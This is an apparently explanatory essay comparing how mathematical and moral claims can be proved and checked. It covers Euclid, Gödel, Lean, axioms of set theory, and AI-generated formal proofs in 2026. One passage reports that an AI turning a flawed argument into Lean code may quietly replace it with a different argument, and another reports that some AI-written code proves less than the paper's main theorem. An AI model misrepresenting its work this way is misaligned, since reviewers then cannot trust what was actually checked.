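# Mathematical truth and normative truth compared in structure, proof and checkability

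## What does it mean to say that mathematics can be checked and ethics cannot?

Mathematics and ethics both appear to contain truths that people reach by thinking, without experiments. Philosophers have compared the two since Plato, often focusing on one apparent difference. A mathematician can prove a result to anyone willing to follow the argument, while a person with a moral conviction seems to have no comparable proof to offer. In *Justin Clarke-Doane on Mathematics, Morality, Objectivity, and Reality*, an interview on his podcast, the physicist Sean Carroll describes the popular view that everyone agrees two plus two is four, whereas morality is notorious for its lack of consensus. He adds that the contrast seems weaker on closer examination.

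"There is no largest prime number" is a mathematical claim, and "it is wrong to break a promise for convenience" is an ethical one. A prime is a whole number above 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself. Someone breaks a promise for convenience if, for example, they promised to help a friend move house but stay at home because it is more comfortable.

Euclid proved about 2,300 years ago that there are infinitely many primes, and anyone who doubts it can check his argument. Multiplying together the primes on any finite list and adding 1 gives a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any of them, so none of them divides it. But every whole number above 1 has a prime divisor, so the list must be missing a prime. For 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13, the result is 30,031, which is 59 × 509, and neither of those primes is on the list. A doubter may ask why every whole number above 1 has a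 prime divisor. The reason is that its smallest divisor above 1 must be prime, since any smaller number above 1 that divided this divisor would also divide the original number. Such questions eventually end at a few assumptions about whole numbers.

Someone who mistrusts the mathematician can also give the argument, written out in full as code, to a proof checker, which is a program that tests every step. The best known among mathematicians is Lean, which dates from 2013. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how Lean eases a "trust bottleneck": no researcher can personally verify every result, but a checker lets people build on the work of collaborators they have never met.

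Someone who doubts the claim about promises gets a different kind of answer. The friend can point out that she relied on the promise and now has a van and nobody to carry the boxes, that promises are useless if people keep them only when it suits them, and that the doubter would complain in her place. These are good reasons, and many doubters would accept them. But a stubborn doubter can grant every fact and still ask why any of it makes breaking the promise wrong. W. D. Ross, an Oxford philosopher who gave promises a central place in ethics, wrote in *What Makes Right Acts Right?* (1930) that it was as self-evident as anything could be that a promise gives someone else a moral claim on us. He conceded that if readers did not find it self-evident, "I certainly cannot prove it to them", and he could only ask them to reflect again.

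Ross did not think this put ethics at a disadvantage. He thought the basic principles of duty are evident in the way that mathematical axioms are, and that neither has or needs a proof. If he is right, someone who doubts the duty to keep promises should be compared to someone who rejects one of Euclid's unproved assumptions.

AI has made this contrast matter in practice. The proof assistant Lean checks a proof the same way whether a person or a machine wrote it, and for this reason Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, consider it a natural fit for mathematics done with AI. Developers can also use Lean's results to train a model. No program checks in this way whether breaking a promise was wrong, so for ethical questions developers rely on the judgement of people or other models.

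### The basic terms

A normative truth is a truth about what is good, right or rational, or about what someone ought to do or believe. Moral truths are one kind of normative truth, and the claim about promises may be a moral truth. If people ought to believe what their evidence supports, that is also a normative truth, but probably not a moral one.

Ontology is the study of what exists. Its questions include whether a table exists in addition to the particles that make it up, and whether numbers exist. Critics often make the same complaint about ontology as about ethics, since no experiment or agreed proof settles the question about the table.

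Realism about a subject is the view that it has truths that do not depend on what anyone thinks or feels. In an interview with Carroll, the philosopher Justin Clarke-Doane illustrated it with the twin prime conjecture, the conjecture that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, as 11 and 13 do. A realist holds that the conjecture is true or false whatever people decide about it.

Anti-realists deny realism in different ways. Some moral anti-realists hold that "that was wrong" expresses disapproval, much as "alas!" expresses sorrow. Others hold that nothing is right or wrong. In the philosophy of mathematics, Hartry Field understands the statement that 7 is prime but rejects it when read literally, because he thinks numbers do not exist.

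A formal system is a precise language with axioms and rules of inference that anyone can apply without knowing what the symbols mean. An axiom is a starting statement accepted without proof, such as the axiom of arithmetic that every whole number has a successor. A very small formal system has one axiom, the stroke |, and one rule, which allows adding two strokes to any row of strokes.

A formal proof is a finite list of statements, each an axiom or the result of applying a rule to earlier ones. In the stroke system, the list |, |||, ||||| is a formal proof of its last line, but no formal proof of |||| exists. A program can confirm that the list follows the rule without any information about what the strokes might stand for, such as odd numbers.

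A set of statements is consistent if no contradiction follows from it. "Every promise binds" and "no promise made at gunpoint binds" are consistent, since both can be true if nobody ever makes a promise at gunpoint. Adding the statement that somebody once made such a promise makes the set inconsistent.

Reflective equilibrium is the state a person reaches by adjusting general principles and particular judgements until they fit together. The American philosopher John Rawls proposed it as a method, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, it now dominates moral and political philosophy. In an example from Knight's *Reflective Equilibrium* (2017), a person considers the principle that lying is always wrong but judges that one particular lie would not be, and so has to revise the principle or the judgement.

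### Four properties in one claim

The statement that mathematics can be checked and ethics cannot runs together at least four properties that a subject might have:

1. People can state it formally, in a language with fixed axioms and rules.
2. People can prove its claims.
3. People can check its theories for consistency.
4. Something independent of the subject tests its starting points.

Formal proof and independent testing do not always occur together. The rules of chess make a good formal system, in which a player can prove that a position is a forced mate and check that no two rules conflict, but nothing outside the game bears on whether the rules are true. Foragers handed down knowledge of poisonous mushrooms for centuries with no axioms or proofs, yet that knowledge was tested independently, since people who ate the wrong mushroom became ill or died.

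Mathematicians had proofs long before they could state them formally. Euclid wrote in ordinary Greek, and logicians did not build formal systems that could express his kind of argument until the late nineteenth century. Spinoza's *Ethics* of 1677 follows Euclid's format, with definitions, axioms and numbered propositions, but people do not agree on its premises. Nietzsche dismissed the format as "hocus-pocus of mathematical form", and thought that moral philosophers who pose as impartial reasoners start from a wish or a hunch and find the arguments afterwards.

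Clarke-Doane (2014), in *Moral Epistemology*, points out that a mathematical proof is a deduction from axioms, which shows that if the axioms are true, so is the theorem. Ethical arguments can do the same. For example, every act that breaks a promise for convenience is wrong; staying home broke a promise for convenience; therefore staying home was wrong. A proof checker would accept this argument, but it would not persuade someone who doubts the first premise. People who say that ethics has no proofs presumably mean that it has no deductions from premises that already have a good claim to be true. How far mathematics has such premises is disputed, because Clarke-Doane argues that its axioms are often less obvious than its theorems.

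"Proof" also has an everyday sense. In *Subjectivism in Ethics*, a chapter of a widely used textbook, Rachels and Rachels imagine a student who complains that a test was unfair because it dwelt on trivia, covered material from neither the readings nor the classes, and was too long for anyone to finish. They argue that if all this is true and the teacher has no defence, nothing more is needed to prove the test unfair. They add that proving a claim is different from persuading someone to accept the proof. That is a fair point about stubborn listeners, but it helps less with a case like abortion, where both sides have reasons and no common way to weigh them.

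Weighing moral duties against each other is a separate difficulty, which Ross recognised even though he talked of axioms. A triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles whatever else is true of it, but whether it is right to keep a promise depends on the other facts of the case. Ross thought he would be justified in missing an appointment made for some trivial purpose if he could help the victims of an accident instead. He therefore called promise-keeping a prima facie duty, one that counts in favour of an act but that a weightier duty can override. He thought no principle takes us from the competing duties to the verdict, and he compared the final judgement to judging the beauty of a whole poem from its merits and defects. If he was right, people who agreed on every moral axiom would still be unable to deduce what to do on a given day, which is most of what they want from ethics.

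Consistency can be hard to check, even in mathematics. One contradiction shows that a theory is inconsistent, but failing to find one after a long search does not show that the theory is consistent. Mathematicians cannot always rely on a proof either. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that a consistent formal system containing a certain amount of arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013). Moral philosophers constantly look for contradictions too, but they seldom use a formal system. Knight's case of the lie, for example, checks for consistency in plain English.

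Harman (1977), in *Ethics and observation*, considers the principle that you should always choose an outcome in which five people live and one dies over one in which one lives and five die. A doctor has six accident victims and can save either the worst injured or the other five. Saving the five seems right, so the principle passes. Another doctor could save five patients by cutting up a healthy man for his organs. That seems wrong, so the principle fails. These are tests of a sort, and anyone seeking reflective equilibrium runs many like them. But Harman observes that they compare a principle with our feelings about imagined cases, and those feelings already belong to morality, so the tests are not independent of it.

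Ross would have resisted the complaint, because he took the moral convictions of thoughtful people to be the data of ethics, just as sense-perceptions are the data of natural science, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010). Harman argues that the two kinds of data differ, because a person's upbringing and psychology seem enough to explain a moral conviction without assuming that it is true.

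### Two uses of the comparison

Harman then compares "You ought to keep your promises" with "5 + 7 = 12". Nobody perceives the number 12, but physicists use mathematics to explain what they observe, and he concludes that their observations indirectly support mathematics. They never seem to need a moral principle to explain their observations. The comparison therefore counts against moral realism.

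Other writers have used the contrast to the same end. Clarke-Doane cites James Rachels's 1998 remark that mathematics has proofs and that such familiar methods do not reach moral facts. Rachels was not simply a sceptic, as the case of the unfair test shows, but his remark captures what many people have in mind. Brian Leiter argues from disagreement among experts in *Moral Skepticism and Moral Disagreement* (National Humanities Center, 2010). Kantians and utilitarians have refined their theories for two hundred years, yet they still disagree about whether an act is right because of the reasons behind it or because of its results, and hardly anyone changes sides. Leiter thinks the best explanation is that there are no moral facts and that the theories meet the psychological needs of the people who hold them. He allows that the contrast with mathematics may be one of degree.

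The philosopher Ralph Wedgwood replied beneath the essay that this disagreement is mostly about first principles. He said moral philosophers agree a great deal on concrete matters, such as that we are normally obliged to keep our promises. This agreement is evidence against Leiter's sweeping conclusion that there are no moral truths, but not against the narrower point that ethics has no agreed foundations.

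The practice of likening ethics to mathematics is much older. Clarke-Doane (2024), in *Précis of Morality and Mathematics*, traces it to Plato, who compared knowledge of the Good to knowledge of geometry. Gill, in *Morality is not like mathematics*, finds the comparison in four early modern philosophers, John Locke, Ralph Cudworth, Samuel Clarke and John Balguy, and argues that it fails in all of them and in their present-day successors. In 1903 G. E. Moore used it to explain moral error. If a man adding 5, 7 and 9 starts by taking 5 + 7 to be 25, he will get 34, but nobody concludes that the sum has no correct answer. Moore thought ethics differs only in being more intricate, which makes it far harder to convince people of their mistakes.

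In *Ethics without Ontology* (2004), Hilary Putnam claimed that the arguments against realism are virtually identical in mathematics and ethics, and that philosophers who resist them in mathematics often give in to them in ethics. According to Metapsychology's review of the book, Putnam held that mathematics does not describe a special class of objects, and that nobody should give up realism about it for that reason. Much of ethics does not describe objects either, so the same reasoning applies there. As Clarke-Doane complains, Putnam asserted that the arguments are parallel without arguing for it.

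Clarke-Doane sides with neither camp. He holds that moral beliefs are no worse justified than mathematical ones, but that the subjects differ in objectivity. A question is objective, in his sense, if it has only one right answer. He thinks questions about what to do are objective and many questions in pure mathematics are not. Whether he is right to separate the two subjects matters because people with a scientific outlook tend to accept mathematical truths and reject moral ones, on the grounds that physics is full of mathematics but makes no use of moral truths. Clarke-Doane thinks nobody yet knows whether a person can consistently do both.

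## What does a mathematical proof establish?

Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes leaves many steps unstated. It assumes, for example, that a number which divides two others also divides their difference. Mathematicians fill in such steps without noticing, but a proof checker can work only with steps that are written out.

A version of the proof that suits a checker shows that for every whole number n there is a prime larger than n, so no prime is the largest.

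1. Multiply together all the whole numbers from 1 to n, a product that mathematicians write as n!, and add 1.
2. Let p be the smallest divisor of n! + 1 that is above 1. Then p is prime, as the smallest divisor above 1 always is.
3. Suppose p were no larger than n. It would then be one of the numbers that make up the product n!, so it would divide n!.
4. In that case p would divide both n! and n! + 1, and therefore the difference between them, which is 1. But no number above 1 divides 1.
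5. So p is larger than n.

When n is 5, for example, n! + 1 is 121, which is 11 × 11, so p is 11.

To check this in Lean, a mathematician first writes the statement in code and then the argument. Most people write the argument as short commands, such as an instruction to suppose the opposite or to apply a known lemma, and Lean expands these into a full formal proof. A small part of the program, the kernel, then checks the result. Step 4 uses a lemma: if p divides a, and p divides a + b, then p divides b. The kernel substitutes n! for a and 1 for b, then checks that the proofs supplied for the two conditions prove "p divides n!" and "p divides n! + 1". If they do, it accepts that p divides 1. If the author mistakenly supplied a proof that p divides (n + 1)! instead, the kernel rejects the whole argument. It checks the lemma's own proof in the same way, and so on back to definitions and axioms.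 Finally, it checks that the conclusion matches the statement the mathematician wrote at the start.

Few people who write proofs in Lean start from nothing. Lean's shared library, mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems that any new proof can use, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026).

Checking a proof is mechanical because each step is a comparison of symbols and there are only finitely many steps. Finding a proof requires a search. If a mathematician has ten plausible moves at each point, a proof of fifty steps is one path among 10⁵⁰, and many wrong paths look promising until late. A program could in principle check every possible string of symbols, shortest first, and would eventually find a proof if one existed. If none existed, it would run forever, and nobody watching could tell whether to keep waiting. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing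 showed in 1936 that no program can decide, for every statement of arithmetic, whether it follows from the usual axioms. Pierre de Fermat wrote his "last theorem" in the margin of a book around 1637. The first proof, by Andrew Wiles, came in 1995 and ran to 129 pages, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*.

### What mathematicians agree on when they accept a proof

Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, has asked why mathematics largely avoided the replication crisis that hit other sciences. Clarke-Doane, in *Proof and Agreement in Mathematics*, replies that it is less clear than it looks what mathematicians agree about. When they all accept Euclid's theorem, they might be agreeing on any of three claims:

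1. There are infinitely many primes.
2. It follows from the Peano axioms that there are infinitely many primes.
3. It follows from the Peano axioms, in classical logic, that there are infinitely many primes.

The Peano axioms are the standard starting points for arithmetic. Most mathematicians use classical logic, in which every statement is either true or false. Intuitionists reject classical logic, and do not accept that a number exists just because assuming it doesn't exist leads to a contradiction.

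The bare claim that there are infinitely many primes is bold. Clarke-Doane asks whether mathematicians know something about the number of objects in the world that physicists do not. The claim that the theorem follows from the axioms is more cautious, but it still depends on which logic is correct, and most mathematicians have taken no position on that. Someone can accept that the theorem follows in classical logic and still think that classical logic is mistaken or, like Hartry Field, that numbers do not exist.

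A proof checker certifies only that a theorem follows from the axioms its users supply, by the rules its designers built in. If a user added "7 is not prime" as an axiom, Lean would accept proofs that relied on it, and would list it among their assumptions if asked. Lean uses a form of type theory rather than the Peano axioms. Bertrand Russell developed type theory as an alternative to set theory after he found a contradiction in the idea of a set of all sets that are not members of themselves. Hales describes a 1997 result by Benjamin Werner that allows set theory and a system of Lean's kind to be translated into each other, provided that the set theory includes some extra axioms about very large infinite sets. So a theorem proved in Lean is roughly one that follows, in classical logic, from the standard axioms of set theory and those extra ones. Mathematicians also disagree about whether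 the axioms are true, which is a separate question.

Clarke-Doane thinks that people can disagree even about what follows in a given logic, since they may use different logics to check it. An ultrafinitist, who denies that extremely large numbers exist, could deny that some enormously long string of symbols is a proof. Clarke-Doane concedes that such disputes are rare, but argues that proof cannot explain why, because it already requires some agreement about logic. This seems right, although it matters little for a proof as short as Euclid's. A philosopher with unorthodox views about logic can run Lean on it and will see the same output as everyone else.

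### Truths that a system cannot prove

Kurt Gödel's two incompleteness theorems, published in 1931, make it very hard to maintain that mathematical truth is just provability. That view is the premise of a natural argument that ethics has no truths because it has no proofs from agreed axioms.

The first theorem applies to any formal system that is consistent, has axioms that a program could list, and can express and prove a modest amount about adding and multiplying whole numbers. Any such system has a statement in its own language that it can neither prove nor refute. Gödel's original version required a condition somewhat stronger than consistency, but J. Barkley Rosser showed in 1936 that consistency was enough. The second theorem, that such a system cannot prove its own consistency, requires the same conditions and slightly more arithmetic.

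Gödel gave every statement and every proof a code number, so that a claim about proofs becomes a claim about numbers. He then built a statement, usually called G, which is equivalent to "no number is the code of a proof of G". If the system could prove G, some number would be the code of that proof. The system can verify this by calculation, so it would also prove that G is false, and it would be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore has no proof of G, and since G is equivalent to there being no such proof, G is true.

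Gödel's first incompleteness theorem applies only to some systems of axioms. Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929 that arithmetic with addition but no multiplication has axioms that prove or disprove every statement in its language. Taking every truth of arithmetic as an axiom would also settle every statement, but no program could list those axioms, and nobody could use them to check a proof.

G looks contrived, but mathematicians have since found more natural examples. One is about a sequence that starts with a number written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written in the same way. Changing every 2 to a 3 and subtracting 1 gives the next number, changing every 3 to a 4 and subtracting 1 gives the one after that, and so on. Starting from 3, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, it climbs for so long that the number of steps before it reaches zero has more than 121 million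 digits. In 1944, Reuben Goodstein used set theory, which is stronger than the Peano axioms, to prove that every starting number eventually leads to zero. Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris proved in 1982 that the Peano axioms, if consistent, are not enough to prove this.

If the standard axioms of set theory are consistent, they can neither prove nor disprove the Continuum Hypothesis. This hypothesis, which Georg Cantor proposed in 1878, is that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers, which correspond to the points on a line. The standard axioms are called ZFC, after Ernst Zermelo, Abraham Fraenkel and the axiom of choice. In 1938 Gödel showed that if ZFC is consistent, adding the Continuum Hypothesis produces no contradiction. In 1963 Paul Cohen showed the same for its negation.

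Strictly, these results concern formal proofs, which few mathematicians write. Yet Clarke-Doane observes that almost everyone agrees that looking for an ordinary proof of the hypothesis from ZFC is a waste of time. Some set theorists, such as Hugh Woodin, look for new axioms instead. This agreement suggests that an ordinary proof is good only if it could be turned into a formal one.

Anyone who thinks the axioms of mathematics are true must accept that some mathematical truths cannot be proved from them. Someone who believes the Peano axioms, for example, must also believe that they are consistent, since truths cannot contradict each other. When proofs are coded as numbers, the consistency of the axioms becomes a fact about whole numbers, and the axioms do not prove it. A stronger system can prove it, but the same argument applies to that system. The Continuum Hypothesis is a less certain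 example, because some philosophers think it is true in some universes of sets and false in others.

The argument that moral claims cannot be true because nobody can prove them thus assumes that truth requires proof, a principle that fails in arithmetic. That helps the moral realist only a little. Mathematicians know that Goodstein's theorem is true because they proved it by other means, and they have proved hundreds of thousands of other theorems. A critic can drop the principle and still ask what the moral realist can offer instead of proof.

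### What machines checked in 2026

For decades people had to write formal proofs by hand. Thomas Hales, who proved the Kepler conjecture about the densest way to pack spheres, estimates that formalising his proof took about 20 person-years. In 2026 AI models took over much of the work of writing formal proofs.

On September 4 Anthropic announced the first complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which its model Claude wrote in 11 days. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, has a five-year grant to formalise a more modern proof of the same theorem. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog, he reports that he compiled all 13.4 million lines and that the proof checks out. He adds that mathematicians learn "essentially nothing" about the theorem from it, since he was already 99.9% sure the theorem was true and most number theorists were surer still. He is interested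 in the proof for what it shows about the technology. If a machine can check thousands of pages of literature in 11 days, it can soon check new research as it is produced, including papers that rest on results "known to the experts" that nobody has written down.

A more thorough test came in October, when the company Axiom Math finished checking the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of transformations in which any two combine to make another and each can be undone, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and the classification is a complete list of them. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, in more than 500 articles. Tanswell and Berg report in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics* that even mathematicians who worked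 on the proof believed it contained many errors, but that experts could easily repair them all.

That belief was largely correct. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a project of 24 days and 43.1 million lines of code. Most of the errors were minor, such as misprints and missing conditions, but 34 departures from the published record were more noteworthy. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, an important step in the classification. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, found a problem in a published argument for it and used a different one. Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, says that the proof was wrong but the theorem is true. Mathematicians had relied on the theorem, and their confidence turned out to be justified. This counts against the simple view that they believe only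 what they have proved, since their trust also rested on how well the result fitted with everything else they knew, which is much the same way that people defend moral principles.

OpenAI's release of October 6 was far larger and less thoroughly checked. It contained 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, by a model that had worked on about 4,000, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code. The company withdrew three the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had ruined an argument in one of them and a construction on which the other two depended. None of the three had Lean code. A reader can easily miss a wrong sign, but Lean's kernel would have rejected a formal proof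 with one at a crucial step.

### Whether the statement is the right one

A checker can confirm that code proves a statement, but a person still has to confirm that the statement means what its author intended. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard gives a two-line attempt at stating Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. This statement is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Anthropic's proof avoids the mistake by requiring a, b and c to be above 0. In *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (2026), Asher adds that the proof uses only Lean's standard axioms, although some of its intermediate results differ from those in the papers it follows.

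Buzzard's faulty version would do little harm, because nobody could prove it. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If someone defined "prime" as "not divisible by 4", Lean would accept a proof that there are infinitely many primes, but the result would not be Euclid's theorem. In his post on Xena, Buzzard counts about 38 of the roughly 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code where the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the accompanying code proves only one of its corollaries. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved more, but a reader who saw the Lean file might easily assume that Lean had checked the main result.

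The statement can also be very long once it includes every definition it depends on. For the classification of finite simple groups, the crucial definitions take up about 5,600 lines, and Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups on the list. He thinks the best evidence that they are right is that Axiom's code proves the theorem. If an error in the code had replaced one of these groups with something else, the real group would be missing from the list, so the claim that the list is complete would be false and presumably unprovable. The proof is good evidence, but it would not reveal a definition loose enough to let in extra groups.

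The same problem arose in physics when OpenAI gave a committee of five experts a formal proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, exists as a piece of mathematics. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), the physicists who examined the proof, write that a computer settles whether it is valid, and that the hard question is whether it proves the announced theorem. The first formal statement was slightly too weak to show that the theory in question was Yang–Mills theory. The committee devised stronger tests, which the proof passed.

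A formal proof can also differ from the written one. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) examine OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can become infinite. They argue that the Lean version does not correspond to the argument in the paper. An AI asked to turn a flawed argument into working code may replace it with a different one without saying so. If the formal statement is correct, the theorem still holds, but Lean has not necessarily checked the written argument. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can resolve the ambiguities of mathematical prose in every case, though a person can still check a particular translation.

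Riehl's proposed norm for computer proofs responds to this gap. As Clarke-Doane reports it, mathematicians would not count an artificially generated text as a proof unless it pairs a natural-language account with a formal version of every definition, theorem and proof, the proof assistant accepts the formal version, and human experts vet both. Clarke-Doane reads this as a policy about what to accept, not an analysis of what "proof" means. The policy is sensible but demanding. Applied strictly, it would exclude the new proof of the classification, because no referee can read its 43.1 million lines. Requiring referees to vet the definitions and the final statement would be more realistic.

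### Can a language model's proof justify belief?

Tanswell and Berg argue that even if language models became more reliable than the average mathematician, their proofs would still not give us properly mathematical justification. A model learns from finitely many examples, which always fit more than one pattern. They borrow the philosopher Saul Kripke's function "quus", which gives the same results as addition until the total exceeds some enormous number that nobody has yet reached. A model that had learned quus instead of plus would have passed every test so far. It might even treat 2 + 2 as 4 everywhere except on line 1,389 of a proof. They conclude that however good a model's record is, we could be at most very confident in its next proof. They compare this to a statistical test showing that a number is almost certainly prime, which mathematicians do not accept as a proof.

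They anticipate the obvious reply that human mathematicians also learned addition from finitely many examples. A more direct reply is that a proof checker's kernel applies rules that its programmers wrote down, rather than extrapolating from examples. If a model wrote 2 + 2 = 5 on line 1,389, the kernel would reject the line, whatever the model had learned. The objection therefore has force against a manuscript that exists only in prose, such as the three that OpenAI withdrew, but much less against a formal proof that the kernel has accepted.

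Tanswell and Berg deny that formalisation closes the gap. One good reason for doubt is that a model may have written the formal statement as well as the proof, perhaps using a nonstandard definition. But a person can check the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem in a minute. Checking the statement of the classification of finite simple groups would be a substantial but finite job that several people could share.

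Doubts about relying on computers in proofs are older than language models. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to check a huge number of cases in their proof that four colours are enough for any map. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that no mathematician had seen a proof of the theorem, so belief in it rested partly on a computer experiment. Machines do make mistakes, and Xena notes that Lean has had a soundness bug, a fault that could let it accept a false proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker answered Tymoczko that many traditional proofs also rely on the assumption that somebody calculated correctly. Anyone still in doubt can run the proof on different hardware or through an independently written checker.

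If mathematical justification requires one person to grasp an entire proof, the classification was never justified, even when humans had written every page of its proof. A machine's proof may lack an explanation rather than a justification. Clarke-Doane distinguishes a Platonic proof, which shows why a claim must be true, from an Aristotelian one, which a computer could check without knowing what the symbols mean. Euclid's proof can be both. Millions of lines of Lean can justify believing a theorem without helping anyone understand it.

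### When experts disagree about a proof

The longest recent dispute about a proof concerns the abc conjecture, which is about sums of two whole numbers that share no prime factor, such as 15 + 28 = 43. The primes that divide at least one of these three numbers are 2, 3, 5, 7 and 43. Their product is 9,030, far more than the sum. Occasionally the product is smaller than the sum. For 1 + 63 = 64, the primes are 2, 3 and 7, and their product is only 42. There are infinitely many such exceptions, but the conjecture is that they are nearly always slight, in the sense that for any power above 1, such as 1.01, only finitely many sums exceed the product raised to that power.

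In August 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki, a respected mathematician at Kyoto University, posted four papers, about 500 pages in all, claiming to prove the abc conjecture. They used a theory of his own that hardly anyone else could follow. That November O'Neil (2012) argued in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved* that reasoning is a proof only if its author can readily convince other mathematicians, and that convincing them is the author's responsibility. By that standard Mochizuki had not proved the conjecture, whether or not his reasoning was sound.

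Aberdein reports in *Deep Disagreement in Mathematics* that several mathematicians independently got stuck at the same place, Corollary 3.12 of the third paper. In 2018, the year he won a Fields Medal, Peter Scholze went to Kyoto with Jakob Stix to discuss it with Mochizuki for a week. They left convinced that the gap could not be repaired. Mochizuki replied that they had simplified his theory into a different one, which he agreed was absurd. His own institute's journal published the papers in 2021 with the disputed passage largely unchanged, after a committee that excluded him had handled them. The number theorist Frank Calegari had foreseen a "ridiculous situation" in which abc was a theorem in Kyoto and a conjecture everywhere else.

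Aberdein suggests that this may be a deep disagreement, which on one account is a dispute that no shared principle could settle, as many moral disputes seem to be. But both sides here seem to accept the same test, which is checking the proof in Lean. In 2020 Scholze asked Lean users to check a theorem of his that he was not fully sure of, and they finished in 2022. In *On the Formalization of IUT*, Mochizuki (2026) welcomes Lean as a way to record his theory that is immune to misinterpretation and independent of academic politics, though by April his group had written only skeletal code for the disputed step.

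A separate group in Japan, Project LANA, is also trying to formalise the theory in Lean. Its leader, Fumiharu Kato, had written a popular book promoting Mochizuki's work, but ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026) reports that in July the project was still suspending judgement. Many members could not see how Corollary 3.12 follows from the theorem before it, and could not tell whether there was a real gap or they had failed to understand the argument. Formalisation requires an argument clear enough to translate, and the dispute is about whether Mochizuki has given one. Partial code might only shift the disagreement to whether its assumptions match what he had proved.

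The abc conjecture may be settled another way. Raw Story's *'The world will never be the same'* (2026) reported that on December 7, 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and a colleague had proved it, along with many other famous conjectures, by working closely with Claude. Hunt (2026), in *Levent Alpöge*, found that the release included 41 Lean files that state results but have placeholders instead of proofs. If complete proofs follow and pass Lean's kernel, mathematicians in Kyoto and elsewhere will be able to agree that the conjecture is true, though they may still disagree about whether Mochizuki had proved it.

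## Are mathematical axioms better justified than basic moral principles?

People can deduce moral conclusions from moral principles, and James Rachels presumably did not mean to deny this when he said that mathematics has proofs and ethics does not. A miser, for example, could start from "nobody owes anything to strangers" and validly deduce that giving to famine relief is never a duty.

On the usual view, mathematical axioms are self-evident, so deducing a theorem from them shows that it is true. If no moral principle is self-evident, moral conclusions can't be proved in this way. W. D. Ross assumed the usual view of mathematics when he likened moral principles to axioms, but Clarke-Doane argues that that view is wrong.

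### Which axioms are self-evident?

Philosophers seldom define "self-evident", but they usually seem to mean that understanding a statement is enough to justify believing it. In *Mathematics and Metaphilosophy*, Clarke-Doane asks which axioms of set theory meet this standard. He chooses set theory because mathematicians can translate claims from every other branch of mathematics into claims about sets.

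Some axioms of set theory look like truisms. One says that sets with the same members are the same set, so {2, 3} is {3, 2}. Another says that for any two sets there is a set containing just those two. But these axioms do not imply that even one set exists. To show that sets exist, set theorists rely on the Axiom of Infinity, which says that some set contains 0 and also the next number after each number in it. Such a set is infinite, and Clarke-Doane sees little point in calling it self-evident that something infinite exists.

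The Axiom of Choice is harder to classify. It is the claim that for any collection of non-empty sets with no members in common, there is a set with exactly one member from each. For infinitely many pairs of shoes, the set of left shoes is an example. For infinitely many pairs of identical socks, no rule picks out one sock from each pair, but the axiom implies that such a set still exists. Many people find the axiom obvious. Yet given the other axioms, it is equivalent to the claim that the members of any set can be ordered so that every non-empty subset has a first member. The usual order of the real numbers doesn't meet this condition, since there is no smallest number above 0. The axiom implies that some other order does, but the standard axioms, if consistent, don't rule out that no such order can be defined.

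Surprising consequences do not settle whether the axiom of choice is self-evident, because self-evident premises can have them too. But after Ernst Zermelo stated the axiom in 1904, leading mathematicians who understood it argued for years about whether to accept it.

### Accepting an axiom for what it proves

Clarke-Doane's main example is the Axiom of Replacement. Under this axiom, if a rule assigns exactly one thing to each member of a set, the things assigned also form a set. For example, doubling each member of {1, 2, 3} gives {2, 4, 6}, which nobody doubts is a set.

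The axiom of Replacement has more dramatic effects on infinite sets. Set theorists continue counting past the whole numbers. After 0, 1, 2 and the rest comes ω, then ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, and then ω + ω. The other axioms do not prove that ω + ω exists. With Replacement, set theorists can assign ω + n to each whole number n and collect the results into a set, and ω + ω is the next number after those in the set. Most people who understand the claim that ω + ω exists find it plausible, and Clarke-Doane thinks this is why they accept Replacement.

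But Replacement also implies that much larger sets exist. Mathematicians call the size of the set of whole numbers ℵ₀, the next infinite size ℵ₁, and so on. Subscripts can also be infinite, so there is a size with ℵ₀ as its subscript, then a size with that one as its subscript, and so on forever. Replacement implies that some set is larger than all of these. The logician George Boolos wrote that the smallest such size "probably doesn't exist".

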